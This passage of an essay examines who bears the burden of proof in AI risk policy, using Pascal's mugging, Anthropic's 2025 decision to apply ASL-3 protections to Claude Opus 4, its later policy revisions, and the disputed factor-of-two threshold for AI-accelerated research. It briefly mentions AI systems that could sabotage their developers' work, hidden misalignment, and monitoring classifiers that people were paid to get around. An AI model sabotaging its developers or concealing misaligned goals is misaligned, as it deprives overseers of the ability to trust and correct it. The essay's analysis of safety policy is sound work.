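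Price's argument about the burden of proof, which he borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas, is better. Douglas compares an emergency room, which accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with a criminal court, which accepts that some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. In both, the side whose mistake would do more harm has to meet the higher standard. Price concludes that people who want to set aside the risk of extinction need an exceptionally strong case, including an honest estimate of the chance that they are wrong. A sceptic who is 95% sure that the danger is zero, and would put it at 10% if he is wrong, has an overall probability of 0.5%, which is 50,000 times the aviation limit.

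The court example also shows that those who dismiss a warning don't always bear the heavier burden. Supporters of a precaution must meet a high standard too if the precaution would itself do great harm.

### Pascal's mugging

A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers tomorrow to create 10³⁰ happy lives in return. You think the probability that he can do it is 10⁻²⁰. The expected gain is 10¹⁰ happy lives, so you maximize expected value by handing over the wallet. If you lower your credence to 10⁻⁴⁰, he can raise his offer to 10⁵⁰. Price considers this objection, known as Pascal's mugging, because a low enough bar seems to let anyone forbid anything by describing a big enough disaster.

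One defence is to lower the credence at least as fast as the promise grows. This is sensible when the only evidence is the stranger's word, because he can name a large number as easily as a small one. But it can't be a general rule. How often asteroids of a given size hit the Earth, for example, depends on physics and not on how much damage they would do.

Another defence is to cap how much any outcome can matter, so that the stranger eventually has nothing better to offer. But near the cap, saving a billion more lives counts for almost nothing. A third defence is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold. But a government that ignored every risk below one in a million could ignore a thousand separate risks just below that threshold, with a combined probability of nearly one in a thousand.

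Price first replies that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern. This helps against a stranger in the street, but less with AI, where Price acknowledges that there are major figures on both sides. His second reply is that the objection doesn't apply, because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This is right as far as it goes, since someone with a credence of 5% in catastrophe is in the position of the Challenger engineers, not that of the man with the wallet.

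However, the second reply makes the low bar depend on a credence, and people dispute where such numbers come from. Price answers that the Challenger engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that risk managers always have to work with contested expert judgement. A person who says only that catastrophe can't be ruled out can't use the second reply, because the stranger's promise can't be ruled out either. The mugging problem can also arise when one person decides whether to act. Even if the risk is 5%, one person's donation or vote may change it by less than one part in a trillion, so the case for acting would again depend on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous stake.

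### Anthropic's decision of May 2025

Anthropic's policy in 2025 set capability thresholds, including one for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It required stricter protections for any model that reached a threshold and, under a "cannot rule out" standard, for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below one.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains how the company applied this standard to Claude Opus 4. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 reached the threshold, but it applied the stricter ASL-3 protections because it "could not rule out the need" for them.

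The protections included separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards to people who found ways around the blocks, and used more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model. It accepted somewhat higher computing costs and the occasional blocking of legitimate requests, and could remove the protections if later tests showed that the model didn't need them.

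Anthropic did not give a probability that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it had little need for one. Suppose protections impose a burden of 1 and would prevent a loss of 100 if a model has crossed the threshold. A company should apply them whether its credence that the model has crossed is 2%, 20% or 80%. A decision-maker doesn't need an exact number when every credence she could reasonably hold leads to the same action. This is most often true of precautions that are light, narrow and easy to undo. It would be much harder to justify stopping all AI development by the same standard.

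The standard did not apply to everything, either. Anthropic decided that Opus 4 did not need the next level of protection, and that Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, did not come near the threshold. It did not say how confident it had to be to reach either conclusion. Its earlier policy was more exact and required a sixfold buffer for how far a model could scale up before reaching a threshold. Anthropic dropped that requirement in October 2024 because it couldn't confidently predict such a buffer with its methods.

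### What the policy says now

The standard became harder to apply as models improved. In February 2026 Anthropic said of another threshold, for AI that automates AI research, that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It said this required more subjective assessments than it would like. Later that month it rewrote the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, but didn't weaken any existing protection.

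The version in force since July 2026, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December, recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety. For example, a developer whose systems could sabotage its work should argue strongly that they won't sabotage it in a way that substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The argument need not rule out every bad possibility. Amodei writes that risks can never be reduced to precisely zero, and a standard requiring zero risk would forbid every model.

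The weakness of this standard is that someone has to judge what counts as strong. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision. The company may also ask outsiders to comment. In May 2026, for example, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) grades risks in words in its headings, calling one form of hidden misalignment "very unlikely" and the expected harm from known misalignment "low". A reader can't tell whether "very unlikely" means 5% or 0.01%, and for a loss of this size the difference could decide whether a precaution is worth taking.

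OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, which the company at first couldn't rule out for Astra, is structured like Anthropic's thresholds. It describes what a model can do, without setting a maximum probability of harm.

### A threshold at exactly two

The current Anthropic policy contains one important number, in its threshold for automated research. The threshold can be met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, it is plausible that automation is responsible for much of the increase, and continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Double the rate means two years' normal progress in one year. If effective scale normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold, because the gains multiply.

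This is a limit on a rate of progress, which serves as an early warning. A numerical risk threshold in the strict sense sets a maximum probability of harm. NASA's managers told the commission that investigated the Challenger accident that they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic shuttle failure, or one failure in 274 years of daily launches. The physicist Richard Feynman surveyed NASA's engineers, who put the risk at about 1 in 100. The managers' target was precise and demanding, but it protected nobody while the estimates behind it were wrong by a factor of 1,000.

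Anthropic's threshold was tested within weeks of its August report, which said publicly that AI had not yet accelerated the company's progress by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unredacted version expressed less certainty. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

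The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR's estimate ran from roughly 1.3 to 3, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If someone applies the same range to the 1.97 and spreads her credence over it in a bell curve on a ratio scale, her credence that the true factor is above 2 is about 48%. Judged by the best estimate alone, Anthropic has not crossed the threshold, but if precautions are required unless Anthropic can rule out having crossed it, they should already be in place. Someone maximizing expected value would treat a credence of 48% almost the same as one of 52%.

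The conclusion of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of statement. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, and also thought it plausible that those models had crossed the early warning threshold. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

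On 10 November Anthropic announced in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold after all, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner explains that the policy allows this because the research that causes faster progress is already over by the time tests show it, so waiting for observations could make the decision too late. The disadvantage is that outsiders have little to check. Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company had also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

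### Who has to prove what

The table compares the standards. Under a numerical rule, the burden of proof depends on the rule's wording. A law could require a company to show that it is under the limit, or a regulator to show that the company is over it.

| Standard | Evidence it demands | Who bears the burden | How people can misuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability of harm | A defensible estimate for the whole chain of events | Whoever must show that the risk is under or over the limit | Quoting a precise figure that rests on guesses |
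| Measured limit, such as double the rate of progress | A measurement or forecast with its margin of error | Usually whoever must show that the limit has been reached | Reporting 1.97 as safely below 2 |
| "Cannot rule out" | Enough to exclude the danger | The developer | Demanding a certainty that no test can give, or never saying what counts as exclusion |
| "Strong argument" | A reasoned case that answers the main objections | The developer | Letting the company judge its own case |

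Opponents of a precaution can misuse "cannot rule out" as well. A company could refuse to act on signs of sabotage until its critics had excluded every innocent explanation, and no evidence could do that either. To prevent both abuses, a rule can state in advance what would count as ruling out the danger, such as a credence below 1% after tests that would probably have revealed it. This makes "cannot rule out" a numerical standard and keeps the burden on the developer, but it exposes the rule to false precision again. A regulator can limit this problem by requiring a margin of error with the estimate and by increasing protections gradually as the estimate approaches the limit.

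Two commitments in Anthropic's current policy also depend on what it can establish about competitors. The company commits to delaying a highly capable model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. It also commits to matching competitors' safety measures, but only if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments themselves. Anthropic therefore has no duty to delay when it is unsure what competitors are doing, though it may still choose to pause. In 2025, by contrast, doubt about what a model could do led to more protection.
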